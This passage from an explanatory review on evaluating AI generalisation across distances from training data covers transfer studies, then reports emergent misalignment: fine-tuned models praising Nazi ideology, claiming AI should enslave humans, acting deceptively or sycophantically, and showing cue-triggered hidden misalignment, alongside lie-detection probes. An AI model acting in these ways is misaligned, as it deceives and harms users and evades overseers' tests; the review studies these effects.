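Problems on the higher levels are harder as well as more distant. Their average Codeforces difficulty rating is 1706 on levels 0 and 1, about 1736 on level 2 (an estimate by GPT-5), 1905 on level 3 and 2076 on level 4. The difference in difficulty can't explain why two methods differ on the same level, since both face the same problems, but it could explain part of the decline from level to level. The untrained model's pass rate hardly changes across levels, because Zhang and colleagues filtered all the problems by how well that model did on them, but training may still help less with harder problems.

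The last two levels aren't clearly in order either. Text similarity to the original problem averages 0.373 at level 3 and 0.346 at level 4, with a spread of almost 0.1 at each level. The levels are separated by whether a problem shares a family with the original, but a family can be as broad as "data structures" or "mathematics". In the maze example, the supposedly unrelated problem is also about paths through a network. Reinforcement learning gained more on level 4 (13 points) than on level 3 (9 points), so these gains may reflect a general improvement at contest programming rather than anything carried over from a particular problem.

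Reinforcement learning's advantage in far transfer also disappeared when the number of training problems rose from 64 to 256. It still beat fine-tuning on level 1 and, by a smaller margin, on level 2, but all methods performed similarly on levels 3 and 4. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the original experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reinforcement learning led by 7 points on level 1, 5 on level 2, 7 on level 3 and 2 on level 4, at a recall of about 0.5. The evidence for its advantage is therefore stronger in near transfer than in far transfer.

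Even some of the near results need checking. *The Generalization Spectrum* gives two different level 2 pass rates for fine-tuning after 500 steps, 0.32 in one table and 0.14 in another. Some runs used an earlier set of level 2 stories, which may account for the difference. If so, the wording of the stories matters about as much as the choice of training method.

All five levels also use contest problems in the same format. Even level 4 is close to the training data on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions of field, purpose and setting.

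### Whether fine-tuning had a fair chance

The fine-tuned model had one solution per problem, and each training step covered all 64 problems, so it saw the same solutions about 900 times before it reached 0.6 recall. Reinforcement learning produced new attempts at every step. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference in data explains the gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task, such as science and planning.

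Fine-tuning on one correct solution per question did worse than reinforcement learning on these tasks. When Hou and colleagues fine-tuned on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts closed the rest, perhaps because many contained useful intermediate steps. The best mixture of data beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning on this mixture can't replace reinforcement learning.

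The comparison between near and far transfer also depends on when in training the model is tested. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in programming and science, and it followed instructions less well than before. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Performance outside mathematics often fell before recovering, and it recovered more slowly than performance in mathematics. An evaluator who picks a checkpoint by its near score could therefore choose one where the far scores are at their lowest.

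No such recovery seems to have happened in the Spectrum, where fine-tuning's level 3 pass rate stayed between 0.18 and 0.21 from step 100 to step 1,900. The model may have been too small to recover. Ren and colleagues found smaller gains in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and little or no gain in one with 1.7 billion.

The habit of recognising a problem by its wording may also be avoidable. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of fine-tuning's apparent failure to training prompts that always use the same instructions. When the training data included varied prompts and worked reasoning, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their tests, both with changed instructions and with harder tasks. The profile in the Spectrum therefore reflects one fine-tuning recipe, in which a small model is trained on few problems with one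 solution each.

### Harder, combined and unfamiliar mathematics

Other graded tests define distance by the kind of reasoning a new problem needs. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) generated mathematics problems from 40 templates and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with reinforcement learning. They tested the model on harder problems of the same type, on problems that combine two skills it had practised separately, and on problems that look familiar but need a new strategy.

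Training transferred best to harder problems, though unevenly. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 61 points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points one level up, while in geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. Training transferred less well to problems that combined skills: the model gained nearly 70 points on one individual skill, but improved by only a few points or not at all on most combined problems.

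Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero after training, and in one case it fell. Training on standard questions about the rank of a matrix raised accuracy on such questions by 56 points, but lowered it from 70% to about 40% on questions that needed a different approach.

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini on problems of increasing complexity. All four scored near full marks on the easiest level and fell towards zero on the hardest. These models date from early 2025, so the levels at which they failed are weak evidence about current systems.

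Combining skills may not always be a larger distance than solving harder problems. In a follow-up on programming, *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on separate skills, such as simulating a ball in a rotating box and a rotating object in a fixed one. The model transferred what it had learned to combined problems, although less well as they became more complex. It was still weakest on problems that needed new strategies. Performance therefore drops at different points in two tests with the same three categories, which is a reason to treat such categories as labels rather than measured distances.

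### Chain-of-thought on letter puzzles

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch so that they would know what the training data contained. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned to transform strings of letters step by step. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA.

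The table shows how the models did as the test combined these operations in less familiar ways. An exact match requires every step and the final answer to be right. Edit distance measures how much of the output would have to change to be correct, so lower is better.

| Test | Exact match | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% | 0 |
| New combination of known operations | 0.01% | 0.13 |
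| Known operation combined with an unknown one | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only unknown operations | 0% | 0.30 |

The models fail completely at the first step away from the training data when scored by exact match, but they get gradually worse when scored by edit distance. The sudden failure is partly because exact match gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong letter.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed to produce exact answers even for strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to produce four. Random changes to the prompt's format hurt performance more as their number grew, and inserted symbols hurt it most.

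These models were trained only on letter puzzles, so their failures are weak evidence about models with broad training. However, Zhao and colleagues found similar trends after fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the puzzles. They also found that the failures were easy to repair, as the models quickly learned unseen combinations that made up just 0.015% of the data for further training.

### Longer lists and different words

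The most recent of these tests, from Jiang and Zhai's *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), uses a very simple task. Each prompt lists, in shuffled order, who stands directly in front of whom in a line of 4 to 1,024 people. The model must say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. A longer line lengthens the prompt more than it deepens the reasoning required, because a model can find the person at the front by looking for someone who is never behind anyone.

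Changing the words without changing the logic reversed the ranking of two models. With "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1 averaged 93.1% over all lengths and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 81.4%. With "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 fell to 70.9% and Qwen rose to 86.2%.

A test can stop just short of the length at which a model's accuracy drops. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.9% on lines of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people it scored 94.0%, and only 65.0% when Jiang and Zhai reworded some of the facts, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". The longest prompts also presented the facts differently from the others, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

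Jiang and Zhai also trained Qwen3.5-9B on relations other than "in front of" and "behind", then tested it on those two. Fine-tuning reached 100% on the relations used in training but left accuracy on "in front of" and "behind" at 54.5% to 56.4%, compared with 55.6% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 81.2%. This looks much like the result for new stories in the Spectrum, but the two methods used different data and budgets, and the 81.2% comes from the better of two runs. Jiang and Zhai warn against reading the result as a general ranking of training methods.

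The improvement also didn't extend to long lines. In lines of 256 people or more, the model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same answer to both wordings of a question slightly less often than expected by chance.

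## How narrow fine-tuning can change distant behaviour

Fine-tuning a small model on 64 contest problems did not improve its performance on unrelated ones. In other experiments, fine-tuning on one narrow task has changed a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to it. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, first reported in a February 2025 preprint.

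### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with a program, and the reply is code with a security flaw, with no warning or comment. One reply copies a file and then lets every user of the computer change the copy.

The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training, while the original model rarely did. The team then asked both models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another GPT-4o model scored the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning ones harmful or hostile to people, 20% of the time, and the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Betley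 and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. With the newer GPT-4.1, about 50% of answers were misaligned.

They also trained three kinds of control model:

- models that learned from secure code
- models that learned to comply with harmful requests
- models that learned from the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class

None of the control models became misaligned in a similar way. The last control suggests that the flawed code alone doesn't cause the effect. Betley and colleagues hypothesise that the apparent intent behind the replies matters, because giving flawed code to someone who didn't ask for it looks malicious.

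### What each test would have concluded

Suppose a developer fine-tuned GPT-4o like this on purpose, to produce material for security exercises. If she tested only its coding, she would see that the training had worked but miss the misaligned answers. She also might not be able to distinguish this model from the teaching control, which learned to write the same code.

A test on the eight unrelated questions alone would catch the problem in this model but could miss it in others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked similar questions both plainly and with a cue from the training data. For models trained partly on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string. For the teaching control, it was a note about preparing class materials.

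| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned, plain questions | Misaligned, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

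All five models would have passed a test that used only the plain questions. The teaching control works well for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1. The cue alone doesn't explain the 7.1%, because GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same cue.

Testing at several distances would tell these cases apart. The developer could use coding tasks, then general questions in a code format, then plain general questions. The model trained only on insecure code fails all three, and Betley and colleagues found that its answers were worse in the code format than in plain form. The mixed models fail on questions in the code format but look safe on plain ones. But we can't plot all three results as one curve, because we count flawed programs in the coding test and harmful answers in the other two.

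### Newer models and other kinds of harm

Later work has reproduced the effect in many models, but unevenly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code has this effect only in versions specialised for programming.

In the broadest comparison so far, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They tested eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, with 3,202 prompts, leaving out any prompt on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

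shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

The denominator is the headroom, which here is the distance between the original rate and the worst possible rate. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

The last two are the newest models in the comparison, but this doesn't show that newer models are immune. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched. Gemma-4's average shift is low, but its shift in deception was 0.425. Even before fine-tuning, models gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time. For a model that started at 60%, a shift of 0.425 would be a rise of 17 points, to 77%. At the other end, Ministral lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its shift may be incompetence. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training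 run.

Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average of 0.00 misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions across the eight models, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Even a test at the right distance can therefore miss a change if it measures the wrong behaviour. Across all 104 fine-tuned models, however, results on the eight questions correlated strongly with the overall size of the shift, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

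### A general trait, or closeness to the training data

The most common explanation is that narrow training changes a general trait of the model. A language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. If malicious speakers are the most likely to write code with security flaws that the user didn't request, training on such code strengthens the model's internal representation of those speakers, which affects its answers on every subject.

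Two papers provide direct evidence that such representations exist and affect behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a feature in GPT-4o, a pattern in its internal activations, that pushes the model towards misaligned answers when researchers strengthen it. In pretraining documents, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. When they strengthened a single feature in an aligned model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Adjusting features in the opposite direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

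That explanation appears incomplete, because it implies that misalignment should be about equally common on all prompts that leave room for it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the average training prompt. The study used 822 real chatbot prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and measured distance in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harm after fine-tuning averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

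That figure overstates how well we could predict the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning, and explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to three of Li's four training datasets, the exception being insecure code, so some of the correlation for those three may come from how much freedom a prompt allows.

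Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuning a model on insecure code with instructing it to be evil. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 under the instruction, and they conclude from this difference that fine-tuning doesn't create a general evil persona. But the −0.08 average combines very different results. Under the instruction, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo-3.1, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma-3.

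Their evidence against a single shared trait is stronger. After they fine-tuned Olmo-3.1 on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction in its activations most associated with misalignment lowered this to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from an Olmo fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

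I think the two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Fine-tuning may strengthen a trait-like feature whose effect depends on how closely a prompt resembles the training data, and different datasets may strengthen different features. The training method also matters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that a light form of fine-tuning on insecure code moved Qwen2.5 models towards a misaligned persona, while updating all their weights on the same data moved them away from it.

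*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead proposes that narrow fine-tuning weakens earlier safety training. That can't be the only cause, because Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment in a model that had never had such training.

### Good behaviour at several distances

Repairs can also spread widely. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models with harmful answers about one topic, then trained them on good answers about another. Almost any set of good answers brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 topics. However, *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites work at Anthropic in which standard alignment training made a model safe on chat-like prompts but left it misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a repair which seemed to need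 only a few examples depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

It can also be hard to tell what has transferred. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples of honest answers. Ordinary chat data, included as a control, also led to high honesty scores.

Lie detectors show more clearly how a desirable ability changes with distance. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that use a language model's activations to tell true or honest statements from false or dishonest ones. Most of their results are for Llama-3.3-70B. They trained each probe on one kind of statement and tested it on others:

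- **The same kind:** AUC was above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance.
- **Other kinds of truth:** probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics.
- **Lies told for a purpose**, such as hiding insider trading: transfer was good on some benchmarks and poor on others.
- **Sycophantic lies**, where the model gives up its own answer to a science question to agree with the user: AUC was about 0.55.

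A probe trained on empirical facts would be almost useless for detecting sycophantic lies, even though these lies concern science and look closer to empirical facts than fiction does. A developer who tested the probe only on fiction and ethics would probably conclude that it detects falsehood in general.

A probe trained on all the kinds of lies did well on all of them, so the activations contained a usable signal for sycophantic lies that the narrower probes had missed. It is less clear which kind of wider training helps. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that using the single best probe for all types of deception raised AUC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type raised it by up to 0.108. The larger figure is an upper bound, because the researchers matched probes to types after seeing the results.

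Ying and colleagues included one more target, whose labels depended on the setting. They told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then counted *true* statements as lies because they broke the instruction. Probes trained on ordinary truths again scored about 0.55 on this target. A probe trained on this target scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it often ranked them backwards.

### Distance for people and distance for models

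The models' behaviour suggests nearly the reverse of human intuition, which places coding far from political opinions and two lies about science close together. An evaluator who orders tests from near to far is therefore proposing a hypothesis about the model, which the results can contradict.

Askin and colleagues tested such an order. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). In one experiment, they made Qwen3-14B misaligned on one combination, then trained a fresh copy of the original model to match the misaligned model's predictions. The table shows the percentage of the copy's answers that were misaligned.

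| Source of the misalignment | Medical tutoring | Finance tutoring | Medical advice | Sports summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 45.2 | 74.8 | 25.8 |
| Sports summaries | 8.5 | 10.5 | 22.2 | 24.5 |

Medical advice is one step from medical tutoring if we count shared attributes, yet the copy in the top row did worse on advice than on tutoring itself. Advice and tutoring may be nearly the same task for the model, since both involve telling the user what to do. Advice may also leave more room for harm, which would explain why it has the second-highest rate in the bottom row. Across their experiments, Askin and colleagues found that misalignment tracked task similarity more than topic similarity. They confirmed this with artificial data in which they controlled both similarities.

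A change of topic can therefore be a weak test of far transfer. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie detector that transferred perfectly between geography, history and science, but may only have learned the template that all the lies shared. A test can also be nearer than it seems because its topic overlaps with the training data. One of Betley's eight questions asks how to make a quick buck, which is related to the training data of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice.

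Models can also treat opposite instructions as similar. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked for its name in the test, the model almost always answered Hitler if that instruction was repeated and almost never did without it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the answer at a substantial rate, though the rates varied greatly between training runs.

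An obvious remedy is to measure distance inside the model. Ying and colleagues did this by comparing the directions a and b of two probes, using the covariance Σ of the activations on the test data:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

Suppose two probes have directions a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). They are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine similarity is 0. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the formula gives 99/101, or 0.98. The probes would score statements almost identically, because the activations vary little along the axis on which the probes disagree. This variance-weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between kinds of statement, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

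However, part of that success follows from how the measure is defined. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the probes was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right, so a probe that agrees with it must do well too. The measure also needs labelled examples from the target, so a developer can't use it to anticipate failures on a kind of lie she has never collected.

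Further training can also change the distances inside a model. Probes trained on four kinds of truth reached an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the version of Llama-3.3-70B without chat training, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The order of tests from nearest to farthest may therefore differ between versions of a model.

Li's measure needs no harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, so a developer can calculate it before training. It works for prompts with different meanings but not for small changes to one prompt. A person would see no distance between a question and the same question with a few random tokens added to the end, yet adding them could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. Measured distance hardly predicted these changes (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12).

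No measure of distance works in every case, but the developer with the insecure-code model can still vary topic and format separately. She can run four tests by giving the model coding tasks and general questions, each with and without the Python template. If the template changes the results more than the topic does, her ordering of the tests from near to far was wrong.

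## How to summarise and report performance over a range of distances

A profile with twenty distances and three test sets at each contains sixty scores, but someone choosing a system usually wants a single number. There are several reasonable ways to compute one, and the choice of method can change which system ranks first. This is easy to check with the four predictors from the gene example, because their error has a known form, c + kt², where t is the size of the push on X.

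The table shows each predictor's average and highest errors over a range of shifts, and its *stability radius*, the smallest shift that pushes the error past a stated limit. The best value in each column is in bold. "None" means the error is above the limit even at t = 0.

| Predictor | Average, 0 to 2 | Average, 0 to 4 | Highest, 0 to 2 | Highest, 0 to 4 | Radius, limit 4 | Radius, limit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
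| Partialling out | 4.33 | 8.33 | 7.00 | 19.00 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Least squares | **3.81** | 5.59 | 5.00 | 10.33 | **1.32** | 2.50 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 4.13 | **4.46** | **4.35** | 5.33 | none | 4.92 |
| Causal | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5.00** | none | **unlimited** |

The average error over shifts from 0 to T is c + kT²/3. If the range ends at 1, partialling out has the lowest average, though only narrowly (3.33 against 3.37 for least squares). Least squares has the lowest average if the range ends at 2, anchor regression if it ends at 4, and the causal predictor if it extends beyond 6. The error limit matters just as much as the range. The causal predictor has an error of 5 at every shift, so it is the safest choice if the limit is 6 and useless if the limit is 4.

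To choose a column, the biologist needs to know how strongly future laboratories are likely to shift X and how large an error would spoil her experiments, neither of which is in the profiles. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn against preparing for either too narrow or too wide a set of shifts.

### Averages, areas and weights

The area that Ektefaie and colleagues report for a SPECTRA curve is the average performance, because the spectral parameter runs from 0 to 1. For rifampicin resistance, logistic regression has a seemingly good area of 0.86 even though it predicts no better than chance by the end of the curve, because its scores are high over the rest of the range.

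The area under the curve also depends on which measure of distance we plot on the horizontal axis. Suppose one model scores 90%, 80% and 50% at settings of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores 80%, 75% and 70%. If we join the points with straight lines, both areas are 0.75. Now suppose the overlap between training and test data falls from 100% to 0% over the same range, and we plot the same scores against the fraction of overlap removed. If the middle setting removes 70% of the overlap, the first model leads by 0.79 to 0.76. If it removes only 20%, the second leads by 0.74 to 0.69.

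Comparing areas between tasks is even riskier, because the tasks may use different metrics. The protein model ESM2 has an area of 0.91 for rifampicin, which is an average AUC, where guessing gives 0.5. Its area for predicting which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies is 0.26, but this is an average rank correlation, where guessing gives 0.

A plain average treats every distance as equally common. In *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*, Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead weight each distance by how common it is in the intended use. They take the molecules that someone plans to make predictions for, find each one's closest match in the training data, and calculate the share of molecules at each level of similarity. They then average performance across the levels, weighted by these shares. This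 needs no labels for the new molecules. If the intended use changes, only the weights change, so no new training is needed.

The best system can depend on the weights. If 95% of the biologist's future batches have a shift of 1 and 5% have a shift of 4, least squares has the lowest expected error (4.00, against 4.16 for anchor regression). If 20% have a shift of 4 instead, anchor regression has a lower expected error than least squares (4.35 against 5.00). *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) recommends matching the evaluation and the choice of model to the intended application.

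The weighted average assumes that new molecules at a given similarity are about as hard to predict as the test molecules at that similarity. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues had no follow-up experiments to show how well the average predicts performance in practice.

### Gains, headroom and the near-far gap

An average of raw scores mixes what a model learned in training with what it could do before. In the Generalization Spectrum, Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained model's pass rate r_i at each level i from the trained model's rate r′_i:

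gain at level i = r′_i − r_i.

Their aggregate score is the mean gain over levels 1 to 4, and it can hide a complete difference in shape. A paired example in the prompt gains 33 and 34 points on the two near levels and loses 7 and 12 on the two far ones. Reinforcement learning, stopped at a recall of about 0.5, gains 25, 5, 10 and 9. Both means are about 12 points. (Zhang and colleagues print 10 for the paired example, which doesn't match their own pass rates.)

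Levels with different starting points leave different amounts of headroom, so they also calculate

normalised gain = (r′_i − r_i) / (1 − r_i).

If a change in accuracy is divided by the starting distance to a perfect score, a rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 90% to 95% both count as 50%. The formula works badly for losses, though. A fall from 90% to 80% counts as −100%, while a fall from 20% to 10% counts as only −12.5%, even though the second model has lost half its accuracy. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a model at 90% can gain only about half of the 10 points that the formula assumes.

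The *near-far gap* is the average normalised gain on levels 1 and 2 minus the average on levels 3 and 4. A large gap means the improvement is concentrated close to the training problems. The results at a recall of about 0.7 show how easy it is to misread the gap as a measure of quality.

| Method | Near gain | Far gain | Near-far gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.2% | −5.3% | 18.4 |
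| Reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 13.3% | 21.9 |

Reinforcement learning is better at all four levels and has the larger gap. Its gap also widens as it improves, from 4.2 at a recall of 0.4 to 29.9 at a recall of 0.8, while its mean gain rises from 5 to 23 points. A method that teaches the model nothing has a gap of zero, so the gap is only useful next to the two averages it comes from.

### The worst level and the stability radius

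Someone who needs a model to work across the whole range may prefer to report the score at the worst level. This score catches a dip in the middle of the profile if the evaluator tested there. But the worst level is often the farthest one, so the score depends heavily on how far the evaluator tested. With small test sets, it is also biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has lowered.

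The stability radius starts from the other end, by fixing the tolerable error and asking how large a shift reaches it. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that analysts can more easily name an error they could live with than guess the size of a future shift. Their radius isn't tied to one shift direction. It covers every target Q that gives new probabilities to cases already present in the source P:

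radius(y) = the smallest D(Q‖P) among all Q whose average loss is at least y.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(Q/P) over cases drawn from Q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same.

Suppose 90% of the source consists of common cases and 10% of rare ones. One classifier is wrong on 8% of the common cases and 28% of the rare ones. Another is wrong on 5% and 55%. Both have an average error of 10%. For the average to reach 20%, the share of rare cases would have to rise to 60% for the first classifier but only to 30% for the second. The radii are

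0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.75 for the first, and

0.3 · ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.15 for the second.

With more than two groups, many different shifts can reach the limit. The smallest one multiplies the probability of each case by a factor proportional to exp(λ · loss), with λ just large enough to reach the limit. An analyst can therefore estimate the radius from source data alone. Namkoong and colleagues tried this on classifiers that predict who uses healthcare. Two of the classifiers had almost the same accuracy on new data from 2015 but very different accuracy in later years. In this and a second application, the designs with the largest radius kept performing well under a range of shifts.

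The restriction to cases already in the source is serious. If the engineer's street photographs include no night scenes, the divergence to any target with night scenes is infinite, so the radius contains no information about them. With a limit of 30%, the first classifier above would have an unlimited radius because its error is below 30% in both groups, but it might fail completely on a third kind of case. High limits also make the estimate less precise, because it then depends on the few worst cases in the sample. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimation method can avoid this loss of precision.

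Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, let the cases themselves change too. Their search can alter an input, with a penalty θ₁ on the distance it moves, or change a case's weight, with a penalty θ₂. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, as in Namkoong's version, and if θ₂ is infinite, only the inputs can. When both are finite, the radius covers corrupted data and changed proportions together, but the evaluator has to decide how much noise in a picture is equivalent to a given change in the mix of pictures. Labels can't change, so this radius also excludes a city that starts counting scooters as bicycles.

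An evaluator who has measured a profile can read off the radius along that direction, but only as precisely as the spacing of the tests allows. Testing least squares at shifts of 1, 2 and 4 with an error limit of 6 would show only that the radius lies between 2 and 4. The radius also does not indicate whether the error rises gradually or sharply beyond it.

### Separating distance from everything else

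All these summaries assume that the profile shows the effect of distance. Other things often change along with it.

| What else may differ | Control |
|---|---|
| Distant items are harder for any system | At each distance, also test a reference system trained on that target |
| Baseline scores differ between levels, and so does the headroom | Choose items with similar baseline scores, or report both raw and normalised gains |
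| Distant splits leave fewer training examples | Keep the size of the training set fixed |
| One system recalls its training data better than another | Compare checkpoints with equal recall, at more than one level of recall |
| Pretraining already covered the "far" data | Measure the overlap, or use cases from after the training cutoff |
| Several shift directions change at once | Change each one alone, then all of them together |

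The reference system in the first row helps show how much of a fall in scores comes from harder items rather than from distance. Suppose a model scores 80% on near items and 50% on far ones, while systems trained directly on those two targets score 82% and 55%. The model is only 2 points behind on the near items and 5 on the far ones, so most of its 30-point fall comes from harder items.

SPECTRA reduces overlap by deleting samples, which also shrinks the training set. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues offer an alternative that keeps all the data. They link every pair of molecules whose similarity exceeds a threshold, which divides the data into separate groups. They then put whole groups into the test set, smallest first, until it holds about a fifth of the data, so no test molecule's similarity to a training molecule exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold produces the next split. However,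 the smallest groups contain the most unusual molecules, which may be hard to predict for reasons other than their low similarity to the training set. The groups also merge as the threshold falls, and the profile stops when no suitable test set remains.

Researchers may choose a similarity measure partly by how steadily performance falls as similarity decreases. This is a sensible way to check that the measure is relevant, but any steady decline they then report is partly a result of how they chose the measure.

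Pretraining is the hardest of these problems to rule out, because developers often don't disclose what data a model was trained on. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists it with a related leak, in which researchers use the target's labels to choose between versions of a model and then report the chosen version's score on the same target. Evaluators can prevent this second leak by using source data, or data from distances excluded from the final test, to choose between versions.

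Scores that vary widely at the same setting, as in the rifampicin tests, can be a sign of a second shift direction. Ektefaie and colleagues describe another sign, performance that improves as overlap falls.

### How uncertain each point is

With n test items and a pass rate p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model solves 32 of 64 problems, the standard error is √(0.25/64) = 0.0625, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 62%. A drop of ten percentage points between neighbouring distances could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to five points either way takes about 385 problems at each distance.

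The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where many profiles end. If a model fails all 64 problems, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found by simulation that even with 100 items, supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, or a simple Bayesian one. For 0 out of 64, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 5.7%.

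Asking the same question several times helps only in part. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise from a model's varying answers to one question from the noise that comes from having picked these questions and not others. With k attempts at each of n questions,

standard error = √((D + V/k)/n),

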